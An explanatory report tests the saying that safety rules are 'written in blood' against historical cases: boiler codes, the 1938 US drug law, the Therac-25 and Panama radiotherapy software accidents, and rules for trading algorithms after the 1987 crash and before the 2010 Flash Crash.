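# Whether safety norms for new computational tools historically required disasters first

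## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Safety norms are shared standards for how people should build, check or use a tool. They range from a professional society's guideline to a law with penalties. Many people believe that nobody writes them until people have died. Aviation has a saying that regulations are "written in blood", which AVweb's *In Case You Thought Airline Flying Was Always Safe, Consider 1958* uses along with a harsher term, the "tombstone mentality". In *Robots Are Already Killing People*, the computer security writers Schneier and Ottenheimer (2023) state as historical fact that major disasters "have needed to occur to spur regulation". *Risky Artificial Intelligence* (Lupo, 2023) gives an academic version of the claim, that high-technology regulation has followed "a path studded with incidents", each of which gave regulators knowledge they lacked. All three authors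 are arguing about AI, but their historical evidence comes from older machines.

Two American disasters are the standard examples. In March 1905, a steam boiler exploded at the Grover Shoe Factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. According to the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors, the outcry led to a state Board of Boiler Rules about two years later and a national boiler code in 1915. In the autumn of 1937, a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed 105 patients, according to *Elixirs, diluents* (1995). The manufacturer had dissolved the drug in a poisonous solvent without testing the mixture. The next year, Congress required manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it.

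Boilers, though, had been killing people for most of a century before Brockton. *The True Harnessing of Steam*, a history by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, counts 159 explosions in the United States in 1880, the year the society was founded, and more than 2,000 in the society's first decade. Congress had required inspections of steamboat boilers since 1838, also after a run of explosions. Design World, a trade magazine, dates the society's first boiler testing code to 1884, twenty-one years before Brockton. But until Brockton, there was no set of boiler rules that factory owners had to obey.

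The drug law has a similar history. Reformers had a bill before Congress from 1933, according to USP's *1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (FDCA)*, but it was deadlocked until the elixir deaths. The bill was already a response to earlier injuries. FDA's *Part II*, a chapter of the agency's official history, describes an exhibit of legal but harmful products that officials used to argue for reform, including an eyelash dye that blinded a woman and a radium tonic that slowly killed its users. Ballentine (1981), in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, writes that by 1937 the parties had settled most of their disagreements, but Congress had stalled anyway. The deaths got the bill moving and also led Congress to add the section on new drugs, to prevent a repetition. The saying about blood therefore covers two different effects of a disaster, speeding up a bill and adding to its contents.

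### Three versions of the claim

"Written in blood" can mean any of the following:

- no safety norm of any kind appears before a disaster;
- no binding norm appears before a disaster;
- no norm that works appears before a disaster.

The claim that safety norms of any kind required a disaster first is false if a single professional body published even a weak guideline before the tool it covered had hurt anyone.

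Testing the claims about binding norms and working norms requires comparing cases. Hardly anyone says these claims hold without exception, so a single counterexample would not refute them. AVweb, for example, writes that the bodies "usually" come before the rules. Defenders of the claims mean that legislators and regulators tend to wait for a disaster, and establishing a tendency requires many cases, including some in which nothing went wrong. It is harder still to establish whether a norm works, because that requires comparing accidents before and after it, or people who followed it with people who did not.

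A norm can be binding without being effective. The United States had a federal drug law from 1906, but it did not keep Elixir Sulfanilamide off the market. Ballentine explains that when officials seized the remaining stock, their only legal ground was misbranding, because the word "elixir" implied an alcoholic solution and the product contained no alcohol. If the maker had called it a "solution", officials would have had no authority to recover it.

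### Tools and norms

In this report, computational tools are software whose output people or machines act on, whether it calculates, simulates, advises or controls. They include programs that run radiotherapy machines, algorithms that trade on stock exchanges, programs that simulate stresses in a structure or the flow of a fluid, the software in aircraft and industrial plants, and the calculators doctors use to estimate a patient's risk or dose.

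This report covers both software that calculates and software that controls machines, because errors in either can cause physical harm, as when an engineer builds to a wrong stress figure or a wrong command turns a motor. They differ in how much time and human judgment come between the error and the harm. The engineer may have weeks to doubt a number, but nobody can step in during the fraction of a second between a flight computer's command and the movement of a wing flap. If the report covered only calculating software, most of the harms in it would be slow, indirect ones that investigators struggle to trace to a program, and it could not show whether sudden, visible harm brings norms sooner.

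A safety norm becomes a *binding norm* when someone can enforce it by refusing approval, ordering a shutdown, fining or suing. A voluntary norm can become binding later. For example, ASME's boiler code began as rules that volunteers wrote for their own profession, and ASME reports that 49 of the 50 states have since adopted parts of it by law. The date a norm was introduced and the date it became binding therefore need separate entries.

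A norm is *anticipatory* if its makers adopted it before the tool had caused a serious accident or loss, and *reactive* if they adopted it because the tool had caused deaths, injuries or a large loss. Norms adopted after an accident but for another reason, such as cost or the convenience of having interchangeable parts, belong to neither class.

A *near miss* is an error or event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Lupo's definition of an AI incident includes cases where a system "nearly caused" harm as well as cases where it did. That suits a study that aims to gather as much information as possible. It would beg the question in a test of the saying, because a norm that followed a near miss would count as written in blood even though nobody had been harmed. A norm that responds to a near miss is anticipatory, provided the tool had not already caused serious harm.

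The *trigger* is the event or concern that the makers of a norm gave, at the time, as their reason for acting. Dates alone can suggest the wrong trigger. South Carolina was the last American state without a boiler law until one took effect on 18 May 2005, seven weeks after a boiler explosion there killed an operator named Tommy Jarvis. But according to the National Board, the state senate had already passed the bill when Jarvis died, so the explosion cannot explain that vote. The bill was the twentieth attempt in thirty years. This time nobody opposed it, because its drafters had met the main interest groups beforehand and left out pressure vessels, the part that commercial users most disliked. After the explosion, Jarvis's family pressed legislators and the governor, who was reportedly leaning towards a veto. The National Board campaigned for the law and has reason to emphasize the campaign,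 but the order of events is a matter of record.

### Why a disaster might have to come first

Political scientists and students of technology have each offered a reason why rules might come only after harm. Political scientists point to the *focusing event*, a sudden, harmful and visible event that moves a problem onto the political agenda. John Kingdon coined the term in 1984. In his account, problems, ready-made policies and political moods develop separately most of the time, and advocates of a policy wait for a chance to join the three. A disaster can provide that chance, because advocates can present it as proof that existing policy has failed and offer the solution they already had, as the drug reformers did in 1937.

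Thomas Birkland made the idea of a focusing event precise enough to test, and in *After Disaster* he applied it to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Under his 1997 definition, as set out in *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), a focusing event is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of future harm, concentrates that harm on a particular place or community, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at virtually the same time. ASME notes that most nineteenth-century boiler explosions drew little attention beyond their own town. The definition helps explain why one burning factory amounted to a focusing event when thousands of small accidents spread over decades did not.

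Birkland's definition includes events that only reveal a possible harm, so a near miss could in principle have the same political effect as a disaster. The Exxon Valdez oil spill broke a long deadlock and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, but DeLeo and colleagues point out that many disasters change no policy, and that school shootings in the United States draw attention but don't often change the law. Birkland (2019) concedes in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* that an event's focusing power can be judged only by what followed. The theory would be circular, and could never be proved wrong, if an event counted as focusing only when a law came after it. Birkland therefore refers to *potential* focusing events and defines them by features that an observer can check when the event happens.

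The other reason concerns knowledge. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, argued in 1980 that to avoid a technology's harms, people must know the harms are coming while they can still change the technology. In what is called the *Collingridge dilemma*, people can change a technology early on but don't know enough about its harms, and by the time they do, "control has become costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. His example was the car. In 1908 engineers could have altered it easily, but nobody could foresee what it would do to city air. By the time the pollution was obvious, roads, industries and habits had grown up around the car. Collingridge recommended favoring decisions that people can correct quickly and cheaply, and keeping other options open.

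Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, found a gap in the remedy of keeping a technology easy to correct. Doing so costs money, and nobody can decide how much to spend without forecasting how bad the mistakes will be, which Collingridge had ruled out. Croy thought that most technologies lie somewhere between the two halves of the dilemma. The electric car of 1990 was new, but people could predict far more about it than about the petrol car of 1908. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that a new technology often does its damage in a familiar way, such as through a known pollutant, and that industrial countries have controlled many such risks since the 1970s. Rare catastrophes are different, because most people who run a complex system will never experience a severe failure they could learn from.

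If Collingridge is right, people in the years before a disaster could not have known enough to act, whereas if the obstacle was attention, somebody did know but those with the power to act were attending to other things. The elixir case fits the attention theory. Medical journals had already reported that the solvent, diethylene glycol, could damage the kidneys, and Ballentine writes that a few simple animal tests would have shown the mixture to be lethal. A norm would have had to require only well-known, inexpensive checks.

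### Five facts for each tool

To compare one tool with another, one needs the same five facts about each:

1. when the tool came into wide use;
2. when its first safety norm appeared;
3. when its first binding norm appeared;
4. when it first caused serious harm;
5. what trigger the norm's own documents name.

The date of wide use is needed because a norm can seem early even when people had already relied on the tool for decades. The dates of the norms and of the first serious harm show which came first. Only the trigger can show that an accident caused a norm, and it has to be identified from documents of the time, since people writing later tend to remember the most vivid event.

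Factory boilers are a fair first test. About 100,000 were in service in the United States by 1890. ASME's testing code dates from 1884, and the binding Massachusetts rules followed the Grover explosion by two or three years. Serious harm had begun long before either, so boilers support the saying on the order of events, and the 1884 code is not a counterexample. It is less certain than the usual story implies that Grover triggered the Massachusetts rules. Modern histories cite that explosion, but the title of one bill from the time, the Massachusetts Senate's *An Act To Provide For Better Protection Of Stationary Boilers Against Explosion* (1907), doesn't mention a particular accident.

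### Disasters that did not happen

The hardest obstacle to a fair test is selection bias. Disasters lead to inquiries, court cases and anniversaries, but a disaster that a norm prevented leaves no record. Anyone who starts from famous disasters will therefore find mostly reactive norms, whatever the true proportion.

Thalidomide is a rare case in which we can see the disaster that a safety norm prevented, because it happened in countries without that norm. The blog essay *Unsafe at Any Algorithm* describes how Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, kept asking the sedative's manufacturer for more safety data and refused to approve it, while by 1960 companies were selling it in 46 countries. It caused severe birth defects in at least 10,000 children. Ballentine credits the new-drug section of the 1938 act with sparing the United States. If nobody had sold thalidomide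 anywhere, Kelsey's requests would look like pointless delay today. Congress still added a reactive norm in 1962, when it tightened the drug law in response to the harm abroad.

The selection problem also affects the people who make rules. Campaigners for a boiler law in South Carolina had no accident figures to show legislators, because without such a law nobody had to report accidents. In American aviation, the difficulty comes from a good safety record. The Flight Safety Foundation has described how regulators must weigh the cost of a new rule against the lives they expect it to save, valued at about $6.4 million each when the foundation was writing. Major US airlines had by then gone more than a decade without an accident, so the regulator could barely justify a rule on pilot fatigue. Under this accounting, norms that work make the next norm harder to adopt until somebody dies, which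 makes the saying truer than it would otherwise be.

The opposite mistake is to credit an early norm for every later year without a disaster. The tool may never have been very dangerous, or its users may have been careful for other reasons. Starting from the tools instead of the accidents removes some of the bias. Where no disaster occurred, useful evidence also comes from errors that reviewers caught because the norm had them check, from near misses, and from places or periods in which people used the same tool without the norm.

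## Radiotherapy software: rules that followed deaths

The order of events in radiotherapy software fits the saying that safety rules are written in blood. Between June 1985 and January 1987, a computer-controlled machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses of radiation to six cancer patients in the United States and Canada, and rules for the design of medical software came afterwards. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), Leveson and Turner reconstructed the events from lawsuits and the files of both countries' regulators. They judged these the most serious computer-related accidents yet admitted outside the military. It is harder to show that the deaths caused the later rules.

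Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a company owned by the Canadian government, built the Therac-25 to treat tumors with either electrons or X-rays. For shallow tumors, magnets spread the electron beam to a safe concentration before it enters the patient. For deeper tumors, the beam hits a target that converts it to X-rays, and a cone-shaped filter evens them out. The filter absorbs so much that the X-ray mode needs a beam current about 100 times as strong. A turntable moves the right equipment into the beam's path for each mode. In a third position, it holds a mirror that helps the operator aim while the beam is off. The basic danger in such a machine is that the strong beam will come on without the target and filter in front of it.

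The Therac-25's predecessors, the Therac-6 and Therac-20, were older designs to which AECL and a French partner had added a computer for convenience. They kept their hardware interlocks, the circuits and mechanical devices that stop the beam if a part is out of place. AECL designed the Therac-25 around the computer and left out many of the interlocks, trusting the software to make the same checks. One programmer had written that software over several years, partly by adapting routines from the earlier models. AECL excluded programming errors from its 1983 safety analysis, reasoning that testing had reduced them. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in a hundred billion and gave no basis for the number.

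### Two software faults

At a clinic in Tyler, Texas, two patients received overdoses in the spring of 1986 because of the way the program handled a corrected typing mistake. Most treatments there used X-rays, so the operator sometimes typed "x" for the mode when she meant "e" for electrons. The error then developed in these steps:

1. She typed "x", filled in the rest of the prescription and reached the command line at the bottom of the screen. The program recorded that she had finished entering data.
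2. The program loaded the beam settings for X-rays and began adjusting the machine's bending magnets, which took about eight seconds.
3. She saw the mistake, moved the cursor up, changed "x" to "e" and returned to the command line before the eight seconds had passed.
4. Another part of the program, running at the same time, read the new entry and moved the turntable to the electron position.
5. The part that set the magnets should have detected the change too. But it looked for edits only while a certain flag was on, and a subroutine switched the flag off after the first of several short delays. It missed any later edit.
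6. Once the magnets were ready, the program went ahead, because its record still showed data entry as finished.

The screen now showed an electron treatment and the turntable was in position for one, but the beam had the settings for X-rays. This was a *race condition*, an error in which the result depends on the relative timing of processes running at the same time. It occurred only when the operator edited quickly, which helps explain why the clinic had treated more than 500 patients over two years before anyone was hurt.

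The machine displayed a misleadingly low dose because so much radiation reached its detectors that they saturated. On 21 March 1986, it showed 6 units delivered out of 202, along with the message "Malfunction 54", which the clinic's manuals did not explain. The operator was used to harmless stoppages, so she pressed the key to proceed, and the machine fired again. The prescribed dose was 180 rads, an older unit of absorbed radiation, and later simulations put the actual dose at 16,500 to 25,000.

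A one-byte counter caused the overdose at Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. While the machine's parts moved into place, a setup routine ran several hundred times, adding one to a variable on each pass. If the variable was not zero, another routine checked the turntable's position. A byte cannot hold a number above 255, so on every 256th pass the variable returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator had put the turntable in the aiming position and happened to give the "set" command at one of those moments. The beam came on at full energy with only the mirror in its way. Over two attempts, the patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86. AECL fixed the fault by having the program set the variable to a fixed value instead of adding one.

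The Therac-20, which had hardware interlocks, contained the same editing fault. The physicist Frank Borger discovered this at a radiation therapy school at the University of Chicago. Whenever a new class of students started on the machine and corrected their entries in unusual ways, fuses blew and it shut down. The interlocks kept the beam from coming on, so the fault had been only a nuisance for as long as the school had owned the machine. The comparison with the Therac-25 covers just one of its two faults, but it isolates the effect of the interlocks on that fault fairly well.

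Leveson and Turner refer to deaths without giving a total, but their case histories show two deaths from overdoses, or three if a Yakima patient who already had terminal cancer is counted. Both Tyler patients died of their overdoses, one after three weeks and the other after five months. The Yakima patient was overdosed in 1987 and died that April of complications related to the overdose. His family argued in a lawsuit that the radiation had shortened his life. A patient overdosed at Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985 died of cancer three months later, according to her autopsy, though the radiation had damaged her hip so badly that she would have needed a new one. The other two patients, one at Marietta, Georgia, and one in an earlier case at Yakima, suffered radiation burns. The woman at Marietta lost a breast and the use of her arm.

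### From denial to suspension

In June 1985 the physicist at Marietta asked AECL whether the machine could have delivered an unspread electron beam. Its engineers said this was impossible. After the Hamilton overdose, AECL blamed a faulty switch, although it could not reproduce the failure. It modified the switch and told hospitals that safety had improved by at least five orders of magnitude. Its warning letter to American users did not mention the patient's injury. In January 1986 Yakima's staff wrote to AECL about a patient with striped burns. AECL replied that the machine could not have caused them and that there had apparently been no similar cases. The staff believed this partly because of the claimed improvement. In March AECL gave the clinic in Tyler the same assurances and suggested an electrical fault. The clinic found none, put the machine back into service on 7 April, and overdosed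 its second patient four days later.

Canada's radiation regulator had asked for changes to the machine before anyone died of an overdose. In November 1985, acting under a 1971 law on radiation-emitting devices, it told AECL to make the machine end a treatment whenever the dose rate went wrong, so that an operator could not press a key and continue. AECL only cut the number of times an operator could do so from five to three. The regulator, a consultant to the Hamilton clinic and the clinic's lawyer each asked for a device, separate from the computer, to check the turntable's position, but AECL did not install one. Such a device would probably have prevented the 1987 overdose at Yakima. It might not have helped at Tyler, where the turntable was in the right position for the prescription but the beam settings were wrong.

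Fritz Hager, a hospital physicist, found the editing fault. After the second Tyler overdose, he took the machine out of service and worked with the operator until they could produce Malfunction 54 at will. AECL's engineer could not reproduce it until Hager explained that the typing had to be fast. Physicists elsewhere heard about the problem informally, which led Borger to test his Therac-20 and report his finding to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Therac-25 users then formed a group. At its first meeting, they described safety devices they had added to their machines and complained that AECL told them too little.

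The FDA first learned of the Tyler accidents from the Texas health department. AECL's immediate remedy was a letter telling hospitals to remove the cap of the up-arrow key and tape the switch beneath it. On 2 May 1986, the FDA declared the Therac-25 defective, rejected the letter because it did not describe the hazard, and demanded a corrective action plan. AECL submitted a plan in June and revised it five times over the next thirteen months. When the FDA asked for a documented software test plan, AECL replied that no single plan existed. Hospitals kept treating patients during these exchanges, and the Yakima overdose occurred in January 1987, eight months after the FDA had declared the machine defective. AECL's quality assurance manager said the changes planned after Tyler would have prevented the overdose.

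In February 1987 the FDA had AECL advise hospitals to stop using the machine for routine treatment, and Canada did the same. An FDA official wrote in an internal memo that the agency could not possibly find every way the software might fail. The FDA therefore insisted on hardware safeguards, and the final plan added a circuit that shuts off the beam after one abnormal pulse, a separate sensor for the turntable, and interlocks that keep the beam off when the turntable is out of position. The suspension lasted until August. Leveson and Turner, writing six years later, record no further overdoses, but AECL had installed only eleven of these machines, so a few years without overdoses are modest evidence that the changes worked.

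### The reasons regulators gave for later rules

The FDA's orders to AECL cite the overdoses directly, but the general rules that came later are harder to connect to them. In July 1987 the FDA produced a technical reference on software development for its field staff, and in September it produced a draft policy on computer products. A year later it drafted guidance for the staff who review computer-controlled devices before sale, which it finalized in 1991. That October, the FDA and an association of manufacturers held a two-day conference to explain the agency's approach to software (Horn, 1991, *FDA-HIMA Conference on Regulation of Software*). The timing suggests that the Therac-25 accidents prompted these measures, and Leveson and Turner write that the FDA had extended its procedures and guidelines to software since the accidents. Neither the timing nor their account shows that the FDA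 gave the accidents as its reason.

The FDA's 1978 regulation on device manufacturing covered how companies made, packed, stored and installed their products, so a company could comply fully while producing exact copies of a bad design. In 1990 Congress gave the agency authority to regulate design as well. In 1996 the FDA issued binding *design controls*, which require a manufacturer to set up and follow procedures for designing a device before production begins. The background section of *Medical Devices; Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP) Final Rule; Quality System Regulation* (1996) attributes the change in the law to a study of device recalls from October 1983 to September 1989, and names no accident. The study traced about 44 percent of the quality problems that led to the recalls to design. In another account, the FDA puts the figure at 45 to 50 percent for 1985 to 1989 and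 writes that it alarmed Congress. The 1996 rule was also meant to bring American requirements into line with international quality standards.

The FDA called the data on software "even more striking". A study of software-related recalls from fiscal years 1983 to 1991 attributed over 90 percent of software-related device failures to design errors, generally a failure to validate the software before routine production. A high percentage is to be expected. Software does not wear out, as Leveson and Turner point out, so almost any fault in it must be a design mistake. A rule that covered only manufacturing would therefore miss nearly all the ways software fails, which was a good argument for design controls whatever the exact figure.

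The Therac-25 recalls of 1985 and 1987 fall within the periods of both studies, so the accidents may well have influenced the rule through them, though only as a small part of the evidence. The recalls studied also involved pacemakers, ventilators and patient lifts, and a company can recall a device before it has hurt anyone. The design controls were therefore a response to a record of failures that included both injuries and near misses, and the FDA would quite possibly have adopted them even if the Therac-25 had never been built. They took effect in June 1997, more than eleven years after the Tyler overdoses, and the agency allowed another year before it would penalize violations.

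A revised rule that took effect on 2 February 2026 replaced most of the 1996 text with ISO 13485, an international standard for device makers' quality systems, according to SimplerQMS's *FDA 21 CFR Part 820 Quality Management System Regulation*, a guide from a software vendor. FDA's *Medical Devices Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024) estimates the net saving at about $532 million a year.

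In 2006, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes technical standards, published IEC 62304, *Medical device software*, a medical counterpart to the general standards for control software. Its published summary describes a common framework of processes for developing and maintaining medical device software, and mentions no accident. The standard does not cover validation or the final release of a device, although missing validation was the main failing the FDA found in its study of software recalls.

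The IEC amended the standard in 2015 but has struggled to replace it. A standards catalogue lists the IEC's proposed new edition, *Health software* (2021), as a dropped project. *Medical device software* (2026), a correction published in April 2026 by the German standards body DIN, still refers to the 2006 text with its 2015 amendment. The Johner Institute, which follows the revision, reported in July 2026 that the working group had dealt with nearly 1,500 comments on a 2025 draft and was about to circulate another. The institute does not expect a final draft before 2028, or publication until perhaps 2029.

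Engineers' habits have been slow to change too. In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective thirty years after the accidents, Leveson complains that many hardware engineers still have too much confidence in software. Where they keep hardware backups, software often controls those as well.

### The Panama overexposures

The Therac-25 accidents involved software that controlled a radiation beam. Errors in treatment-planning software, which calculates how long the beam should stay on, can do the same damage. Between August 2000 and March 2001, the National Oncology Institute in Panama gave 28 patients too much radiation because its planning program, made by Multidata Systems International of St. Louis, calculated the wrong times. Eight of the patients had died by May 2001, when a team of doctors and physicists from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) arrived at the government's request. The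 IAEA's *Investigation of an Accidental Exposure of Radiotherapy Patients in Panama* (2001) concludes that radiation probably caused at least five of the deaths and cancer caused one, and that there was too little information to determine the cause of the other two. The FDA later counted nine deaths and also attributed five to the overexposure.

The trouble began with shielding blocks, which protect healthy tissue from the beam. A doctor wanted dose maps for treatments that used five blocks, but the program accepted only four. At first the hospital's physicists left the smallest block out of the calculation, which put the dose off by a few percent. In August 2000 they found that they could enter several blocks as one by tracing a loop around the inner edges of all the blocks and then another around the outer edges. The program gave an essentially correct treatment time if they traced the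 loops in opposite directions, but about twice the correct time if they traced both in the same direction. The diagram on the screen looked correct either way, and no warning appeared.

Multidata's manual stated the four-block limit and instructed users to verify all results independently, but it did not explain how to trace a block. The physicists checked that staff had copied the program's figures correctly into each patient's chart, but nobody recalculated a treatment time by hand. In November 2000 doctors noticed unusually prolonged diarrhea in some patients and asked for a review. The physicists reviewed the charts and found nothing wrong. In February 2001, while the overexposures were continuing, outside auditors tested the same program with a single block entered in the ordinary way and found its doses accurate to within about 2 percent. Nobody had told them about the new method. The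 physicists did not identify the error until March.

The Panama case is mixed evidence on whether the lessons of the Therac-25 had reached treatment-planning software. The hardware that made the Therac-25 safe would not have helped, because the treatment machine in Panama worked properly and delivered radiation for the time that staff had set. Only an independent check of the calculation or a measurement of the dose could have caught the error. The hospital had quality controls for its treatment machine but none for its planning software. The IAEA recommended that hospitals treat planning programs as safety equipment, and that manufacturers test the programs to make them as foolproof as possible and build in warnings against untested methods.

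Panama's regulations already required a quality assurance program for radiotherapy, and the regulator had been asking the hospital for its written procedures since 1997. The regulator had not yet authorized the radiotherapy department, which was treating patients anyway. In October 2000, two months after the physicists changed their method, the regulator began disciplinary proceedings over the hospital's failure to comply. Despite the rule and the attempts to enforce it, the overexposures continued for another five months.

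The case is weaker evidence about the American design controls, because the hospital had installed its system in 1993, four years before they took effect. The FDA listed three contributing factors: the program's interpretation of the block data, the way staff had entered the data, and the lack of verification at the hospital. In May 2003 the agency obtained a consent decree, a court-approved settlement, that stopped Multidata from making and distributing its products. MD+DI, a trade magazine for device makers, reported that the company's manufacturing problems went back many years. The law was in place well before the deaths, but the FDA did not use its toughest powers until after them.

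### Device law before the accidents

A skeptic could argue that these rules did not depend on deaths, because the law on medical devices was older than the accidents. Congress passed the Medical Device Amendments in 1976, and the manufacturing regulation followed two years later. The FDA needed no new powers to declare the Therac-25 defective in 1986, and Canada's regulator relied on its 1971 law. On this view, the deaths changed how regulators applied the law to software, but the law itself was written in anticipation of harm.

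The reply refutes the claim that binding norms appear only after a disaster, at least for radiotherapy machines as a class. It also fits what people knew at the time. Hardware interlocks were standard in the industry before AECL left them out, and the American Association of Physicists in Medicine set up a group in 1979 to study problems with computers in radiotherapy. Collingridge's explanation, that people cannot know enough before the harm occurs, fits this case poorly because the knowledge was available but no rule obliged AECL to use it.

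The older law also had gaps that the FDA could not close by reinterpreting it. The Therac-25 reached the American market through premarket notification, in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA did not require the more demanding approval process, even though the new machine lacked many of the interlocks that had protected patients on earlier models. Reporting rules applied to manufacturers and importers but not to hospitals, so the FDA did not hear about the Marietta overdose until after the ones at Tyler. In 1989 the head of Congress's audit office expressed great concern in testimony about whether these rules would reveal problems with devices. A study by the office found that the FDA knew of less than 1 percent of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment failures in hospitals. In 1990 Congress extended the reporting duty to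 hospitals and allowed the FDA to regulate design. Before then, the agency could act against a machine with dangerous software, but its manufacturing rules did not let it control how companies designed their machines.

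## Trading algorithms: rules before and after large losses

A trading algorithm is a program that decides when to buy or sell, how much and at what price, and automatically sends the orders to an exchange. Investment funds use these algorithms to split a large sale into small pieces so that it moves the price less. Other firms use them to profit from price gaps that may last less than a second. A faulty algorithm can cause large financial losses before anyone notices. In 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, gave the example of one that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. In two minutes it would place 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

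The SEC published this example on 26 January 2010, in a proposed rule that would require brokers to check orders automatically. The Flash Crash, a sudden collapse and recovery of American share prices, came three months later. Two years after that, the stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a faulty program. Most other rules for trading algorithms followed large losses, starting with the crash of October 1987.

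### The crash of 1987

On Monday 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of thirty large American companies, fell 22.6 percent, the largest one-day fall on record as of 2013 (Bernhardt and Eckblad, *Stock Market Crash of 1987*). Computers played a part through *program trading*, the rapid buying or selling of many stocks at once when certain conditions are met. Carlson (2007), in *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash*, explains the two strategies most often blamed.

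One strategy was portfolio insurance, which used computer models to calculate how much of a fund to hold in stocks and how much in cash at each level of the market. As prices fell, the calculated share in stocks shrank, so the fund had to sell. Fund managers usually sold stock index futures, contracts whose value follows an index, because these were cheaper to trade than the stocks. The other strategy, index arbitrage, exploited gaps between futures and stock prices. When portfolio insurers pushed futures down, arbitrage traders bought the cheap futures and sold the stocks. This spread the fall to the stock market, and the lower stock prices reduced the share that the insurers' models allotted to stocks, which meant more selling.

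According to *10 Years After*, a review by SEC officials Lindsey and Pecora, the insurers should have sold at least $12 billion under their models by the close of trading on the Friday before the crash, but they had sold less than $4 billion. Other traders guessed that the rest of the sales were coming and sold first. SEC staff later concluded that futures and program trading had made the crash faster and deeper but were not its only cause.

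The portfolio insurance programs sold when their designers meant them to, unlike the Therac-25, whose code was faulty. The danger came from so many large funds following the same strategy. The systems that carried and recorded orders did break down. The New York Stock Exchange reported some trades more than an hour late, so investors did not know whether their orders had gone through.

A week before the crash, the *Wall Street Journal* reported concerns that portfolio insurance "could snowball into a stunning rout for stocks" (quoted in Carlson). This warning was weaker evidence than the medical reports on the solvent in Elixir Sulfanilamide, because a market crash, unlike a solvent, cannot be tested on animals. But it shows that some people understood the mechanism, so ignorance cannot fully explain why no rule addressed it.

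The first new rules came quickly. In February 1988, according to the University of Groningen's *Black Monday*, the New York Stock Exchange barred program trading from its electronic order system under set conditions. A presidential task force had just recommended *circuit breakers*, which halt trading when prices fall too far. In May a group of federal regulators proposed closing all American markets for stocks and related products for an hour if the Dow fell 250 points, and for two hours if it fell 400. The exchanges adopted circuit breakers, and by 2013 the New York exchange was set to halt trading when the S&P 500, a broader index, had fallen 7, 13 or 20 percent. These norms were reactive. They applied to the market as a whole and did not require anyone to check a trading program before using it.

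The SEC turned to the exchanges' own computers two years after the crash. In the SEC's *Automated Systems of Self-Regulatory Organizations* (1989), a policy statement of November 1989, it asked each exchange to do three things:

- estimate how many transactions its systems could handle, both in a day and in a fifteen-minute surge;
- run regular stress tests under simulated conditions;
- hire an independent reviewer every year.

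The SEC's main reason for the voluntary program was the failures of October 1987, though it also cited a smaller market fall in October 1989, an earthquake that cut power to an exchange in San Francisco, and the growth it expected in trading.

It is hard to judge whether the reviews worked. Exchange systems performed much better in the market decline of October 1989 than they had in 1987, but the SEC did not issue its policy until a month later, so the better performance came from changes the exchanges had already made. The 1989 decline was also an easier test, because the New York exchange handled 416 million shares on the busiest day, compared with 604 million on the day of the 1987 crash. In 2004 Congress's audit office reported that some participants had not acted adequately on recommendations from the SEC's staff, and it advised making compliance mandatory. The SEC did not do so for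 another ten years.

### A rule proposed before the Flash Crash

By 2010 computers handled most American stock trading, and the SEC's concern had shifted to how orders reached the exchanges. Only brokers can be members of an exchange, but many let customers such as hedge funds trade under the broker's identification code. Under *sponsored access*, the customer's orders went to the exchange without passing through the broker's systems. Some brokers applied no checks before the orders arrived, which traders called "naked" access. The broker was legally responsible for every trade under its code but might not know about a bad one until later.

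Some norms already existed. The New York Stock Exchange and the brokers' own regulatory body had issued guidance, most of it advisory, and the SEC had just approved a rule that required controls on orders sent to Nasdaq, another exchange. No binding norm covered the whole market. In its proposal for Rule 15c3-5, known as the *market access rule*, the SEC (2010) named four earlier incidents:

- In December 2005, a trader at Mizuho Securities in Japan meant to sell one share for 610,000 yen and instead offered 610,000 shares for one yen each. The exchange's rules did not allow anyone to cancel the trade, and Mizuho took a significant loss.
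- On 30 September 2008, a flood of mistaken orders from one firm sent Google's shares down by as much as 93 percent. Nasdaq cancelled many of the trades.
- In September 2009, Southwest Securities announced a quarterly loss of $6.3 million because a smaller broker trading through it had gone far beyond its credit limit. The exchange sent warnings during the day, but the trading continued until the close.
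- On 4 January 2010, mistaken trades pushed shares in the technology company Rambus down by about 35 percent, and exchanges cancelled trades again.

The Google and Rambus incidents were close to near misses, because the exchanges could undo much of the damage. Southwest's loss was real but small. Mizuho's was larger, but a person caused it by typing the numbers in the wrong boxes. The SEC wrote that errors like these happened "with some regularity". It also worried about a more severe accident that could spread through the financial system, and said it "must be proactive".

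Whether this makes the rule anticipatory depends on how broadly one defines the tool. If the tool is trading programs in general, the rule came too late, because the crash of 1987 had already shown that such programs could contribute to enormous losses. But the SEC justified the rule by pointing to recent errors by single firms, not to 1987. The rule was aimed at a different failure, in which a stream of unintended orders reaches an exchange through one firm's connection. Among the incidents the SEC named, no algorithm had yet caused a very large loss in that way, so the rule was anticipatory on this narrower definition.

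The SEC adopted the rule on 3 November 2010, six months after the Flash Crash, but the timing alone does not show that the crash prompted it. In the final release, the SEC (2010) added the crash to its reasons as a "striking example" of how quickly prices could fall, but did not claim that missing checks at brokers had caused it.

The text of the rule is better evidence. The SEC adopted it "substantially as proposed" and left the wording of the financial checks unchanged. It extended the rule to operators of private trading systems whose customers were not brokers, exempted some brokers that only pass orders between exchanges from most of the checks, and let a broker share certain duties with a customer that was itself a broker. The SEC attributed these changes to comments on the proposal. It received 47 comment letters, nearly all of which supported the rule's goal. The Flash Crash may have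 hastened the vote, but there is little sign that the SEC needed a disaster to adopt the rule, as Congress had needed one to pass the 1938 drug law.

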